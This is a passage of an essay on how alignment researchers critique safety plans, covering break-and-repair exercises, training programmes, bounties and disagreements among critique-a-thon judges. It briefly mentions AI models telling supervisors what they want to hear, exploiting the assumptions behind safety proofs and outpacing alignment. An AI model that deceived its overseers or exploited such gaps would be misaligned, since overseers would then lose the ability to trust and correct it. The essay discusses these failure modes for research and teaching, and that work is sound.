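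### Learning by breaking

Other people use bad plans mainly for teaching. In *An Exercise to Build Intuitions on AGI Risk*, Lauro Langosco (2023) describes an exercise that learners do alone. Scientists normally develop judgement by running experiments and finding out that they were wrong, which is difficult when the technology doesn't exist yet. Langosco instead has learners write down a plan for avoiding catastrophe, look for a serious flaw, repair the plan and repeat the process. They have to rely on their own understanding and put aside the thought that cleverer people disagree with them.

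His example begins with an oracle, which a learner might think safe because it has no goals of its own. The flaw, much as in Yudkowsky's dialogue, is that the oracle wouldn't stop a rival company from building a dangerous agent six months later. In the repaired plan, the oracle warns people about dangerous projects and advises them on how to persuade the rival to stop. The learner then needs to look for flaws in that plan too, perhaps by asking what else a machine that is good at persuading people might do.

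A commenter recommends that learners first imagine how an ordinary human would get around the safeguards. If that fails, they can imagine that the human can make ten copies of themselves and think ten times as fast. This keeps the attack concrete, whereas someone who starts with a superintelligence can claim that it would defeat anything. In another version of the exercise, on the Effective Altruism Forum, learners imagine a future self who gives them the solution to alignment and then laughs at them for believing it.

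John Wentworth taught a group version in a six-week training programme for new alignment researchers. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a participant's account, describes groups of two or three working in a shared document. One person listed as many plans as possible while the others wrote objections underneath, and the first person could then add repairs. In week five the groups repeated the exercise and looked for failures that recurred across different plans. Wentworth calls these "taut constraints" and thinks researchers have to face them directly.

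The same week, participants compared alignment plans with things that already exist. Debate resembles a jury trial, which Wentworth considers a bad sign because juries are far from perfect at finding the truth. The participant was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate before dismissing it.

The participant enjoyed the programme but found that the first game required knowing many plans and their weaknesses by heart. Wentworth commented that many of the exercises probably needed more time than he had allowed. Langosco, who has also run his exercise as a workshop, is confident that the underlying idea is useful but less sure of the details.

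None of these accounts measures whether the exercises make anyone better at finding flaws. Organisers could test this without much difficulty by planting known faults in a set of plans, teaching the exercise to half the participants and counting how many faults each half finds.

Kumar later ran a five-week programme on the hard part of alignment, which attracted plenty of interest but had few people able to give good criticism. His *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* reports that 298 people signed up and about 15 (5%) took part. The programme began two weeks late, partly because he had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and found that only he could write it.

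### Who gets the credit

One LessWrong user suggested that unequal rewards cause this shortage. Solving alignment would make someone famous, but refuting a stranger's plan mostly annoys the stranger, and it doesn't look impressive if everyone already believes that most plans are easy to break. The user had offered $1,000 to anyone who changed their view and had no takers.

Even friendly criticism can offend. When Kwa advised people to think for at least five minutes about why their proposals might not work, Double took this to mean that the Golden Rule plan was too stupid to have had five minutes' thought. Kwa said he hadn't meant that, and Double agreed that the advice was good.

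The prizes for building and breaking have differed too. Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano report in *AI alignment prize winners and next round* that they gave six winners a total of $15,000 in an early round of a prize for alignment research. That is 30 times the fund for the first critique-a-thon, and the contest on latent knowledge paid builders far more. These differences partly reflect how much money the organisers had, so they're only a rough guide to what people value.

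People who find flaws in computer security can earn money and respect, because companies pay bounties and public leaderboards rank the finders. Yudkowsky built much of his reputation by breaking other people's plans. Somebody could offer a bounty for breaking an alignment plan and keep raising it. A large unclaimed bounty would be some evidence for the plan, but only if capable people had tried to claim it. The $1,000 offer may have gone unclaimed just because it was on a profile page, where few people saw it.

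Seeing plan after plan fail can also make critics lazy. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 plans are any good. Someone who rejects all of them unread is right 99% of the time but never finds a good one. A careful reader who judges both good and bad plans correctly 90% of the time is right less often, but accepts 108 plans, including nine of the ten good ones. If almost all clever schemes fail, critics have reason to expect a flaw in a new one, but they still need to read it and find the flaw.

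In a LessWrong discussion of this danger, someone answered that security mindset requires a very good reason to believe a design has no flaws. That standard is right for deciding whether to build a system, but too strict for deciding what to read, because it would rule out every unfinished idea.

### Has anyone broken it?

Even careful critics often disagree about whether a plan has failed. The clearest numbers come from a December 2023 critique-a-thon whose judges didn't know who wrote the entries. One entry in *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques* objects to a plan for provably safe AI on the grounds that proofs depend on simplified descriptions of the world, which a superintelligence might exploit. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie gave the entry 8.5 out of 10 for accuracy and Soares gave it 0. Soares thought the right objection to the plan was that nobody can state a property of a capable AI that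 would show it was safe if proved.

Four judges gave the same critique of weak-to-strong training scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2. Some of this spread arises because some judges marked more strictly than others. Soares and Segerie both marked twelve of the entries and averaged 2.6 and 5.4 respectively, although Soares usually gave one overall rating where Segerie scored accuracy separately. They agreed more about which critiques were better than about whether any were good. Leaving out the entry on proofs, their marks for the other eleven had a correlation of about 0.7.

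A second critique of weak-to-strong training raised the familiar worry that a model might learn to tell its supervisor what the supervisor wants to hear. Segerie gave it 4.5, Soares gave it 3, and an anonymous researcher at a major AI company gave it 2. Segerie found it unclear, and Soares wanted more about what happens as the student becomes much more capable. In comments on the other critique, the anonymous judge said experiments had already weakened the worry, because strong models didn't simply copy their weak teachers' errors. So one researcher can treat a counterexample as fundamental while another thinks experiments have begun to contradict it.

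Yudkowsky thinks groups are generally bad at recognising the better argument until overwhelming evidence arrives. He cites a contest in which Open Philanthropy, a major funder, offered prizes for challenges to its views on AI. He says every prize went to an essay arguing that advanced AI was further off or less dangerous than the funder believed, when the correct criticism was that it would come sooner. The two first prizes that Open Philanthropy lists, worth $50,000 each, fit this description. One winner argued that financial markets didn't expect such AI within 30 years, and the other that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. But this is a single contest he picked afterwards, so it can't show how often judges fail to recognise the better argument.

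These disagreements make it hard to reward success. Somebody suggested paying a thousand leading AI researchers $1 million each to work on alignment for three months, with another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers couldn't refute. A commenter objected that the two sides often can't agree on whether anyone has refuted a proposal, and pointed to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Russell over the robot that defers to people. The contest would need a referee both sides trusted.

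It can help to record the assumptions an objection depends on. In one shared document from a builder-and-breaker exercise, the builder proposed that a group of people supervise an AI slightly cleverer than any one of them, then repeat the process with cleverer AIs. The breaker asked what would happen if the AI's abilities suddenly leapt ahead of its alignment. The group wrote that such a leap would defeat the plan, and started a separate branch for the case in which AI improves slowly. People who disagree about how suddenly AI will improve can still accept both branches.
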